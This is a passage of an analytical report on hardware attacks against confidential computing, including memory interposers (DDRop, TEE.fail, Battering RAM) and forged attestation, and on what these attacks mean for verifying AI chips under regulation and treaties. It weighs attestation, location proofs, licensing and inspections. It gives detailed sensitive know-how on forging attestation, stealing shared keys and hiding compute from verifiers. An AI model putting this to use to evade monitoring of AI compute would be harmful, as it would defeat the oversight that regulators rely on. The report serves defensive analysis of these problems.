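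The fixes proposed against relays would not help, because they show that the CPU and GPU belong together, which is true here. The GPU would be on a list of known GPUs, and a list that paired each GPU with its CPU would also match. If the CPU's quote and the GPU's report both contained a hash of their shared session, the hashes would agree, because the two are connected. Direct device assignment would also report the right GPU. Only the claim about software is false, and that is usually what the regulator wants to check.

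As with the ETH Zurich attacks, an operator could instead let an approved VM pass attestation and then take it over in debug mode. Cryptographic integrity would prevent this attack, but not the one that uses a forged measurement.

### AMD hosts and the vendors' position

DDRop also works on SEV-SNP, where it makes a VM use old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the attack uses functions that hypervisors rely on to move protected memory, so it doesn't need a bug in the victim's software. When a hypervisor requests a move, trusted firmware writes the page's contents to a new address. If the interposer discards that write, the VM presumably reads whatever the address held before. The old data would make sense to the VM only if the VM itself had once stored it there.

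The DDRop paper claims forged attestation only for TDX, so on an AMD host, DDRop alone is not evidence that a report misstates what a VM loaded. But the verifier can't assume the VM is still working with current data. For example, after a customer tightens a setting, the operator might restore the older one.

AMD's attestation may not be safe from interposers. Its secure processor also keeps important records in main memory without freshness protection, and Battering RAM forged attestation on DDR4 systems. DDRop might not be able to do the same, because Mior suggests that the secure processor may read the RMP back after initializing it. That would reveal a missing write, unless the attacker could also falsify the data returned.

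De Meulemeester and colleagues notified Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had already declared physical interposers out of scope, so their existing policies don't commit them to a fix.

The researchers respond that the attacker needs only one short visit, which a technician or contractor could make. They also warn that someone could install an interposer or swap in a modified memory module while a server is in transit. An honest operator might not know about this, so even a verifier who trusts the operator would have some reason to check the hardware.

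### What it would cost to restore freshness

DDRop should fail against the version-number tree in the original SGX. An attacker could discard a write and the matching updates to the tree in memory, but not the update to the counters inside the CPU.

A rough calculation shows why Intel didn't keep this design for servers. Take a terabyte of data with a 64-bit version number for every 64-byte line. If each level of the tree is an eighth the size of the one below, the sizes are:

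| Level of the tree | Space needed |
|---|---|
| Version numbers for the data | 128 GB |
| Second level | 16 GB |
| Third level | 2 GB |
| Fourth level | 256 MB |
| Fifth level | 32 MB |
| Sixth level | 4 MB |
| Seventh level | 512 KB |
| Top level, inside the CPU | 64 KB |

The seven levels outside the CPU take up about 146 gigabytes, or one-seventh as much space as the data. The MACs take up as much as another 128 gigabytes if each is as long as a version number.

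The loss of speed is harder to estimate. In the worst case, reading one line requires seven additional reads, compared with four for the 512 megabytes that the older design could protect. A write has to update a counter at every level of the tree. The CPU can keep recently used parts of the tree in its cache, so most accesses would take less work, but a program that accesses scattered addresses in a large memory would benefit less from the cache.

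The slowdown might matter less for AI servers than for most others, because the GPU does most of the work in its own memory. But Intel and AMD sell the same processors for databases and web services, whose customers would also face the extra memory use and delays.

TechRadar mentions probabilistic encryption, in which the same data encrypts differently each time, as another possible hardware change. This would stop an attacker from building TEE.fail's dictionary of repeated ciphertexts, but it would not by itself stop DDRop, because the CPU would still decrypt an old ciphertext unless it also had a way to tell that the ciphertext was old.

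A compromise with less overhead might be to guarantee freshness only for the records that control access. A page table entry takes 8 bytes and covers a 4-kilobyte page, so the entries for a terabyte take about 2 gigabytes. An eight-way tree over those entries would need less than 300 megabytes. The CPU would also have to protect the control structures that hold measurements and debug flags. This could block the route that DDRop took into TDX, but an attacker could still replay the VM's ordinary data.

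Intel could perhaps block the demonstrated attack without new hardware by having the TDX module read each new page table back from memory, bypassing the cache. The module could then detect the leftover entries before the CPU used them. But an interposer could also discard later updates, such as one that removes a VM's access to a page, so the module would have to check each of those too.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the DDR interface with little overhead. If the CPU and the memory module shared a secret key and each kept a count of the messages between them, a missing or redirected write would make their counts differ. Nvidia's encrypted PCIe traffic already uses counters this way. The CPU wouldn't need a tree covering all of memory, but the modules would need new security logic, and the verifier would have to trust whoever made it.

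## Vouching for where a server stands

Until processors can detect stale memory, the practical defense against interposers is to put servers where nobody can attach one. A verifier can't tell from an attestation report whether the operator has done this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs boot from. Anyone with a TDX server can boot the same file in a basement, and the paper says the resulting quote looks exactly like one from a Google data center.

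Three main kinds of evidence can show where a server is. They differ in who vouches for the machine.

### Proof of Cloud

Proof of Cloud is a registry of servers that outside witnesses have checked. A vendor-neutral group maintains and signs it, according to the Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website*. In the procedure outlined in iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, witnesses vet a server's attestation and tie the hardware identifier in it to one machine in one location, and several independent members have to approve the entry before it goes into the registry. A user who later receives an attestation quote can check whether its identifier is in the registry.

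The alliance plans three levels of checking. The first relies on human witnesses, and the other two would add cryptographic evidence and continuous monitoring. Only the first was in operation when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared. Witnesses have to verify each CPU separately, which doesn't scale well, and the public could not yet query the registry directly.

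The alliance is still small and informal. Its charter is a version 0.1 draft, and its website's code repository lists two members, Secret Network and Phala. Chuang and colleagues had broken systems from both. The list seems incomplete, since zkVerify (2025) announced that it had joined, and NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced their support after TEE.fail.

### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, by the developer of BuilderNet, explains how it works:

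1. The provider records the permanent identifier of every processor it buys.
2. When a server first boots, it generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which the operator can replace through a factory reset. Intel signs a manifest that links the PIID to the processors inside.
3. The provider checks those processors against its inventory and signs an endorsement of the PIID.
4. The verifier compares the PIID in the server's quote with the one in the endorsement.

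The PIID is also in the certificate that Intel issues for the server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). A quote forged with a key stolen from a basement server therefore still carries that server's PIID.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a format for the endorsement in which the only claim about the server is its owner's name. The endorsement includes neither the server's location nor any statement that someone has checked the server for tampering. A verifier has to infer both from the owner's reputation.

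POE is close to usable but not yet established. Bronk and colleagues at Intel published their specification in July 2026 as a draft that no standards body has approved. Intel has also released open-source tools to create and check endorsements. When Benny_Intel announced one of these tools in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, it could only extract identifiers, but it can now sign endorsements too. No cloud provider appears to have announced that it issues them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that providers have reason to wait, because Intel plans to put the endorsement inside the quote, which would make any system built before then obsolete. It also reports no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

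### Data Center Execution Assurance

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a computer loads and signs them. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose that the cloud provider certify the TPM in each of its servers. The confidential VM then links its own attestation to that TPM. (Their title uses "proof of cloud" for any such evidence, not just the alliance's registry.)

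The stronger version of DCEA is for customers who rent a whole server and install their own hypervisor:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature measures the firmware, the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, which is a program that acts as a TPM for the VM. The physical TPM stores the results.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only if those measurements match an approved configuration.
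3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the matching public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the TDX quote and a signed statement from the virtual TPM. It checks both signatures, the provider's certificate and the key hash, and confirms that the two sets of measurements agree.

This is meant to stop an operator from running the VM at home and forwarding the verifier's TPM requests to a rented cloud server. The home server's quote would contain the wrong key hash. Comparing measurements alone wouldn't detect the forwarding, because two servers with the same software produce the same values.

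Unlike POE, DCEA also provides evidence about the hypervisor, so a verifier could reject a host whose hypervisor had been modified to carry out attacks like TDXdown. In DCEA's simpler version, for ordinary rented VMs, the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the verifier has to trust the provider more.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and estimated that a full check takes about 0.6 seconds. Of the five providers they surveyed, only Google fully supported both versions. DCEA needs registers for measuring software after launch, which SEV-SNP lacks. Phala has put a related design into its dstack software for Google Cloud. According to Phala's *Attestation Integration*, the virtual TPM in that design signs a hash of the entire TDX quote.

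### What the large cloud providers sign

Google, Microsoft and Amazon already sign some evidence about their own machines. Flashbots points out that Google signs a certificate for each VM's virtual TPM, and the certificate names the VM and the customer's project. A verifier can use it as evidence of location if software links it to the CPU's quote, as Phala's does. The forum post states that Google signs nothing to show that a TDX or SEV-SNP machine is in its custody, but this is true only of the quote.

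| Service | What the provider signs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud confidential VMs | Firmware measurements and virtual TPM certificates | Nothing from Google in the CPU's quote |
| Google Confidential Space | A token issued after Google checks the CPU's quote | Runs only containers |
| Azure confidential VMs | Virtual TPM certificates | The CPU's launch measurement covers Microsoft's software, not the customer's |
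| AWS Nitro Enclaves | One document with the software's measurements | No memory encryption |

Azure's evidence of custody is stronger than Google's, but its evidence about software is harder to check. Microsoft runs its own software, called a paravisor, beneath the customer's operating system inside each confidential VM. The CPU measures the paravisor at launch, and the paravisor's virtual TPM records what loads afterward. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it.

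AWS Nitro is the simplest to verify because AWS designed the system, runs it and signs the result, but it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. Smaller companies such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out TDX servers without any statement of custody.

### Stopping a stranger with a stolen key

These mechanisms are most useful against someone who owns a server, steals its key and claims the server is in a reputable data center. The server's identifier won't be in the registry, and no trusted provider will have endorsed it. Secret Network already uses Azure's signature this way. Servers on Azure can join without manual approval, but others must be added to a list or approved by a vote.

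DCEA alone may not stop this attacker. Rezabek and colleagues prove that it prevents relays, but their proof assumes nobody can forge a hardware signature. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could run the approved VM on a rented cloud server, get a genuine statement from its virtual TPM, and copy the key hash and measurements into a forged quote. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check that the CPU identified in the quote belongs to the provider, for example with POE. Phala's design is harder to defeat, because the attacker would need the cloud server's virtual TPM to sign a hash of the forged quote. The approved software wouldn't request that, so the attacker would have to modify it, and the verifier might notice the change in the TPM's measurements.

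Endorsements can also outlast the conditions that justified them. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap* describes this kind of evidence as a snapshot that depends on the provider's inventory records. If someone removes an endorsed server from a data center without resetting it, the server can keep presenting the endorsement until it expires. Endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

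A factory reset gives the server a new PIID, but it doesn't erase a key that someone copied beforehand. The old key still matches the old endorsement, and POE has no way to revoke a single endorsement. The provider would have to revoke the certificate it used to sign the endorsement, or Intel would have to revoke the server's certificate.

### Insiders and government orders

A provider's signature can be trusted only as far as the provider controls its buildings and staff. Large providers have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that an interposer attack at such a site would involve several people and be hard to keep secret. This argument is convincing for TEE.fail's equipment, but less so for DDRop's compact board, which one technician could install alone.

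Rezabek and colleagues rely mainly on incentives. They expect a cloud company to lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking a customer's server. Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, similarly argues in a comment quoted in the forum post that a single whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business. These incentives give an ordinary customer good reason to trust a large provider, but they matter less when a government orders the attack.

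The forum post uses national security letters as its main example. The US government uses these letters to demand records from a company, and can forbid the company from telling the customer. It issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post seems to overstate what the letters can do, since US law limits them to certain customer records. Forcing a company to hand over keys or alter its systems would require a different legal power.

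The broader concern is still valid, because a government with enough power over a cloud provider could have it change the software around a confidential VM or let an agent attach a device. Power over the CPU vendor could be even more useful. Intel keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning root key, although the post calls it speculative that vendors keep the keys from which each chip's attestation keys derive. With Intel's copy, a government could sign false quotes without touching the server. The provider's endorsement would remain accurate, because the server would still belong to the provider.

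Using providers in several countries helps with only part of this problem. If they all run the same computation, one honest provider can reveal that another's output is wrong. But a secret can leak from any provider that holds it, so sharing it with more providers increases the risk of a leak.

### When the operator is the suspect

DCEA treats the data center as a disinterested third party, which it isn't when a regulator is inspecting the AI company that owns it. The company could truthfully sign an endorsement for a server in which it had installed an interposer. The regulator would learn only that the company owns the server, which the regulator probably knew already.

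The signer must therefore be someone who would not benefit from the suspected cheating and has enough access to know that the statement is true.

| Suspected cheat | Who could sign | Who would have to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A small hosting business | A large data center where it keeps its servers | The data center's staff |
| An AI company that rents servers | The cloud provider, if it has no stake in the AI company | The provider's staff, with outside auditors |
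| A cloud company that runs its own AI | A regulator | The regulator's inspectors |
| A government | The other parties to a treaty, or a joint body | Inspectors whom those parties trust |

Existing mechanisms could support outside signers. Bronk and colleagues allow someone other than the owner to sign a POE, so a regulator could sign for a company's servers. The verifier would have to require the regulator's signature itself, because the format doesn't specify whose signatures to trust. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify servers outside the cloud, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. A registry like Proof of Cloud could require signatures from witnesses who distrust one another.

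The operator may have copied the server's keys before the inspectors arrive, so the order of their steps matters. They would first look for devices between the CPU and its memory. They could then supervise a factory reset, record the new PIID, seal the case and sign a short-lived endorsement. The reset should also replace the attestation keys on servers with several processors, but perhaps not on single-processor servers, whose keys derive from permanent fuses. The inspectors could record the GPUs' certificates on the same visit. They would have to repeat the procedure whenever someone opened the case to replace a part.

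Suppose a data center has 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server. At half an hour per server, the first inspection of all 12,500 servers would take 30 inspectors about five weeks. Later visits could check a random sample of the seals. If the operator had broken the seals on 1% of the servers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Sampling would not replace the first inspection, because a later inspector would find no trace of a key copied before the server was sealed. The operator would also have reason to watch the inspectors closely, since anyone with access to the memory slots could install an interposer to steal the company's secrets.

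## What the attacks mean for governing AI chips by attestation

A verifier can rule out some attacks by reading an attestation report carefully, but others leave no sign in the report. The table compares the main attacks. "Host software" means control of the hypervisor or operating system, which the operator always has. The last column assumes that the verifier sees only the attestation evidence and never visits the server.

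| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What is lost | Does a patch restore it? | Can a remote verifier tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Host software | None | Enclave data, attestation key | Yes, with new keys | Yes, by requiring the new keys |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Host software | None | Enclave keys, correct results | Yes | Yes, from the machine's status |
| VoltPillager (2020) | Open case, host software | About $30 | Enclave keys, correct results | No | No |
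| Voltage attack on AMD's secure processor (2021) | Motherboard | About $42 | VM data, attestation key | No | Only by rejecting the affected generations |
| BadRAM (2024) | Memory modules, host software | About $10 | VM integrity, measurement | Yes | Yes, from a bit in the report |
| WireTap and TEE.fail (2025) | Memory slot, host software | Under $1,000 | On Intel, the attestation key; on AMD, keys inside the VM | No | No |
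| Battering RAM (2025) | Memory slot, host software | $50 | On SGX, all enclave data; on SEV-SNP, VM integrity and measurement | No | No |
| TDXRay (2026) | Host software | None | Prompts | Only by changing the VM's software | Yes, from the VM's measurement |
| Shen and Qin's attack on Milan chips (2026) | Host software | None | Attestation key | No | Only by rejecting all Milan chips |
| Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior (2026) | Host software, sometimes the BIOS | None | VM data and integrity, measurement | Yes | Mostly, from firmware versions |
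| DDRop (2026) | Memory slot, host software, BIOS | $159 | On TDX, VM data and integrity, measurement; on SEV-SNP, freshness | Perhaps for the demonstrated attack, not in general | No |
| SKYFALL (2026) | Host software | None | VM data | Yes | Yes, from firmware versions |

A strict verifier can guard against most of the software attacks by rejecting old firmware and Milan chips. The interposer attacks are a bigger problem, because they work on fully patched machines whose reports look normal. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, calls a leaked Intel key a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" problem, because a verifier can't tell when someone is using a copy of the key.

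None of these attacks extracted the private key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU. How much they weaken a governance proposal therefore depends on which of its steps the GPU can attest to by itself.

### Proving which workload ran

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". One mechanism uses TEEs to prove facts about a workload, such as a model's score on a safety evaluation or the amount of computation in a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which AI chips sign a certificate for every workload, so an inspector could also check that no workload has been left out.

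On current Nvidia systems, the GPU can attest to its firmware and its confidential mode. The program that would write the certificates runs in the confidential VM, so the verifier depends on the host CPU to identify it. An operator who forges the VM's measurement can substitute a program that reports any score they like. If the VM holds the key that signs certificates, even an attack that only reads data could let the operator copy the key and sign false ones.

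The TEE.fail researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, describe confidential VMs as the trust anchor for Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. Proving an H100's workloads therefore depends on CPU technology such as SEV-SNP. Ansari reverses this dependence by treating the H100 as more relevant to AI governance than SEV-SNP because the H100's TEE is on the accelerator. One VM can now control eight GPUs, so Ansari's statement that the technology can't yet handle several is also out of date, though a large training run uses thousands.

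An auditor can check a workload without relying on the operator's CPU by rerunning it on a machine the auditor controls. A forged report from the operator's server then doesn't affect the result. Gloria Z suggests that auditors reproduce randomly chosen declared workloads. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might construct a training record that passes a partial rerun without having done the original computation, so the auditor would need further tests. Rerunning also can't find a workload that the operator never declared.

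### Proving a chip's location

Export controls have created interest in checking where AI chips are. The main proposal uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark. The operator can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so they can't make the chip seem closer than it is. With several landmarks, the verifier can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as feasible in the near term.

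If the GPU signs the reply with its own key, the host CPU only has to forward messages, so none of the attacks in the table would help a smuggler. Relaying the challenge to a rented GPU wouldn't help either, as long as the verifier knows which GPU it is checking, because the rented GPU has a different certificate.

The design is less secure if software in the VM sends the reply. An engineer might choose this for speed, since each millisecond a GPU spends signing adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance. But any attack that reads the VM's memory might expose its key, and an operator who copied the key could install it on an ordinary computer next to the landmark while the GPU was on another continent. A governance scheme should require the GPU itself to sign the timed reply, and Nvidia would have to make that signature fast and predictable.

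### Licensing a chip's operation

A license could make a chip stop working, or work very slowly, unless a regulator periodically approves its use. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. Another design puts the license check in thousands of small circuits across the chip, each with a counter that runs down as the chip computes. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

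In both designs, the GPU checks the regulator's signature on the license with a public key built into the chip. The host CPU only delivers the license, and someone who has stolen Intel's or AMD's attestation keys can't sign one. This makes licensing fairly resistant to the attacks in the table, as long as the license limits only how much the chip computes.

Licensing is much less resistant to these attacks if the license depends on what the chip computes. Baker and colleagues suggest combining licenses with workload certificates, so that a chip keeps its full speed only while its workloads follow the rules. On current systems the certificates would depend on the host CPU, so an operator who attacked the CPU could forge a measurement, get a genuine license from the regulator, and use it for a prohibited training run.

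Owners could also attack the license check in the GPU. The voltage attack on AMD's secure processor made that chip accept a false key during a signature check, and a license check would be a similar target. Ansari expects that well-funded groups could carry out such attacks, and doubts that circuits of 40,000 transistors have enough room for defenses. Nobody has built a working prototype of this kind of licensing. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, plus four years before enough chips have it.

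### Requiring several parties' consent

Some proposals would prevent any party from using a powerful model alone. For example, three governments might keep a dangerous model encrypted unless two of them agree to run it. They could do this with secret sharing, which divides the decryption key into shares that are useless on their own.

Real keys are very large, but the arithmetic also works with numbers below 17. Suppose the key is 11. The governments use a random number, here 4, to compute

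share n = 11 + 4 × n mod 17

Government A gets 15, B gets 2 and C gets 6. Anyone with A's and B's shares can recover the key, because 2 × 15 − 2 = 28, and 28 mod 17 = 11. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every key from 0 to 16 is still equally likely.

Now suppose A owns the data center and asks B to let it run the model for medical research, with safeguards that both have approved. If everyone is honest, the procedure might be:

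1. A starts a confidential VM with the approved software, which will never release the key or the model's weights.
2. The VM creates a key pair. The CPU signs a report with the VM's measurement, B's nonce and a hash of the VM's public key.
3. The GPU signs a report that it is genuine and in confidential mode.
4. B checks both reports, then encrypts its share with the VM's public key. A supplies its own share.
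5. The VM recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over their encrypted connection.

Only the third step depends on the GPU's own root of trust. B has to trust the host CPU for the rest, including the claim that the public key belongs to the approved VM.

If A has stolen the CPU's attestation key, it can get B's share without starting the VM. A creates a key pair on an ordinary server, then forges a CPU report containing the approved measurement, B's nonce and the hash of A's public key. It can get the GPU report from a GPU it owns. The evidence passes B's checks, so B sends its share, 2. A combines this with its own share, 15, and recovers the key to the weights. It can then copy the weights and run the model without the safeguards.

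Requiring more governments to consent wouldn't prevent this. If the scheme needed ten shares, the other nine governments would all check the same false report. Secret sharing protects the key against a party that acts alone, but here the others consent because they believe the report.

A list of known CPUs wouldn't protect B if A had stolen the key of a CPU on the list or had used DDRop to give its own VM the approved measurement.

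Consent is also vulnerable to attacks that only read data. A could start the approved VM, let B check its report, and then use SKYFALL on an unpatched machine to look for the decryption key. On a patched AMD machine, A might use an interposer to extract the private key that decrypts B's share. In both cases, A would get the weights even though the report was accurate.

A can also compromise the connection between B and the VM by relaying a genuine report, if the connection uses attested TLS. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems. B can avoid simple versions of this attack by encrypting its share directly to the public key in the CPU's report, but this doesn't help if A has forged the report or extracted the matching private key.

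If B discovers the theft a month later, Intel can revoke the CPU's certificate, but B can't take back its share or delete A's copies of the weights. The governments would do better to decrypt the model only at a site that they guard jointly. They could use an arrangement similar to the "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues propose for analyzing sensitive data, where one side secures the computers and the other controls what information leaves the building.

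Requiring other parties' consent to start a training run is a different problem, because the data center's owner may already have everything needed for the run. If software in the VM is supposed to wait for the other parties' signatures, the owner can run different software. The GPU itself would have to require the signatures to work, much as it would require a license. The other parties would still need reliable evidence that the run that took place was the one they had approved.

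Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative and knows of no prototype. The open questions include how to manage the keys, what happens when one party doesn't respond, and who chooses the parties.

### Four kinds of adversary

The same attack can be a minor concern in a commercial cloud and a serious one in a treaty.

| Adversary | Access to the servers | Main deterrent | What attestation can still do |
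|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial cloud | Owns them | Loss of customers | Protect customers against remote intruders and many insiders |
| A smuggler | Owns them, beyond inspectors' reach | Little, once the chips have arrived | Show that a known chip is missing or in the wrong region |
| A company evading its regulator | Owns them, but may face inspections | Penalties and whistleblowers | Provide useful evidence if inspectors control physical access |
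| A state | Owns them or can demand access | Other states' reactions | Add to evidence from independent sources |

Ansari assumes that companies trying to avoid regulation would mostly exploit software, that well-funded groups would make selective physical attacks, and that only states could take chips apart in specialized laboratories. These assumptions are reasonable for attacks on the inside of a GPU, but a company could do more to the host CPU than Ansari assumes, because an interposer costs little and doesn't require opening the chip.

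Ansari also argues that even a state couldn't economically probe thousands of chips one at a time, but interposers are easier to use in bulk. For a data center with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, the parts would cost about $2 million if one DDRop interposer per server is enough. The GPUs would cost $3 billion at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. The operator's main difficulty would be keeping the technicians quiet and hiding the devices from inspectors.

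A state has more ways to tamper with AI hardware than a company does. In the DDRop paper, De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or a government as one way to get an interposer into a server. A government might therefore tamper with servers whose owner had meant to comply. Ansari considers a backdoor added during a chip's design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

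### Whether to build on commercial TEEs

Gloria Z makes the most optimistic case for commercial TEEs, arguing that AI companies already want TEEs as a way to protect users' privacy, so regulators could add their own checks to systems that companies have a reason to build and improve. In the post, published eight months after TEE.fail, Gloria Z calls extracting keys with an interposer "relatively low-hanging fruit in an international treaty scenario", but considers such problems fixable through security testing, better designs and hardware that outsiders can inspect.

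This argument is weak because it is unclear who would pay for the repairs. Gloria Z acknowledges that companies gain little from protecting their products against extreme adversaries. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and protecting the freshness of all server memory would impose costs on customers who don't need that protection. Commercial demand will probably keep improving patching and software, but governments may have to pay for protection against a server's owner.

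Three months before TEE.fail, Baker and colleagues judged the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, and applied the same analysis to other high-performance chips in the cluster, especially CPUs. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Their proposal uses chip security as one of six layers of verification. The others are network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

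The interposer attacks are a reason to use this approach, because a forged CPU report doesn't change the readings on a power meter. Inspectors would also look for signs of tampering. But Baker and colleagues say the devices for monitoring networks and power still need substantial research. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, though how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were.

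A more radical approach is to design hardware specifically for verification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG. An AI chip and all its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything that entered or left the AI chip. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the keys that sign evidence and could permanently disable the AI chip. States could agree on the rules the guarantee processor enforces, including licenses, location limits, and a requirement that several states approve a large training run.

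The FlexHEG proposal, published six months before TEE.fail, assumes that a state would try to tamper with the devices. The design avoids two weaknesses of current systems. An attacker would have to open the enclosure to attach an interposer to the AI chip's memory, and the guarantee processor would provide the evidence about the workload instead of the host CPU. In the consent example, B could send its share to a guarantee processor that would let the weights leave only in encrypted form.

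The enclosure is hard to make secure enough because it has to let in power and data and let out heat. An attacker might still be able to cause faults through the power supply or learn something from measurements taken outside the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that early versions might have to compromise on security. According to Ansari, nobody has built the device or tested it against physical attacks. States would also have to monitor the device's manufacture, since a backdoor in the guarantee processor would defeat its purpose.

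Ansari is more cautious about both approaches, and rates flexHEG and governance-grade workload attestation as needing more research. Although the paper came out about five months after TEE.fail, it discusses Foreshadow, Plundervolt and physical attacks in general, but none of the interposer attacks of 2025. It proposes tamper evidence as the standard, as in nuclear inspections, where cheating must leave signs that inspectors can find later but doesn't have to be impossible.

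Tamper evidence is a sensible goal, but current CPUs don't provide it. KU Leuven says Battering RAM can work without leaving any trace, and an operator can remove TEE.fail's interposer after copying the key. Evidence of tampering would have to come from seals, cameras or a flexHEG enclosure.

The main disagreement is about where to put physical protection and how long to wait for it. Inspectors could seal existing servers and guard data centers without waiting for new chips. FlexHEG might eventually need fewer inspectors, but it would arrive years later and leave out older chips unless someone retrofitted them.

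### What sound TEEs would still miss

Even if nobody could break a TEE, an attestation report would describe only one VM. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second VM with a different model or no monitoring. The VMs are isolated from each other, so the approved VM can't report what the second one does.

A small amount of hidden work could be enough to break a treaty. Gloria Z uses a limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a model, from a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and secretly uses 1% of this capacity:

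10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the GPUs always run at full speed, so a real training run would take longer. Instead of setting aside 100 GPUs, the operator could in principle switch every GPU to the second VM for 1% of the time, about 14 minutes a day, though starting and stopping a large run would waste some of that time.

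The result depends heavily on the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare several proposed treaties in *How to Catch a GPU*. With the same hidden capacity, an operator would take about three years to reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and more than 300 years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ in two other proposals. But MIRI's treaty also has a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, which the operator could reach in 12 days.

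To find the missing 1%, a regulator has to account for nearly all of the data center's computation. Power and network measurements could help if they are precise enough. Gloria Z also suggests having a GPU do a quick calculation with the approved model's weights at random times. A GPU that didn't have the weights in its memory would finish too late. These checks are better at catching long interruptions than short ones, so the regulator would have to run them often.

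Undeclared chips are a harder problem, because the regulator can't demand a report from a chip it doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain untraced.

Satellites can usually find a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its data centers, inspectors can't rule out sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At full speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours.
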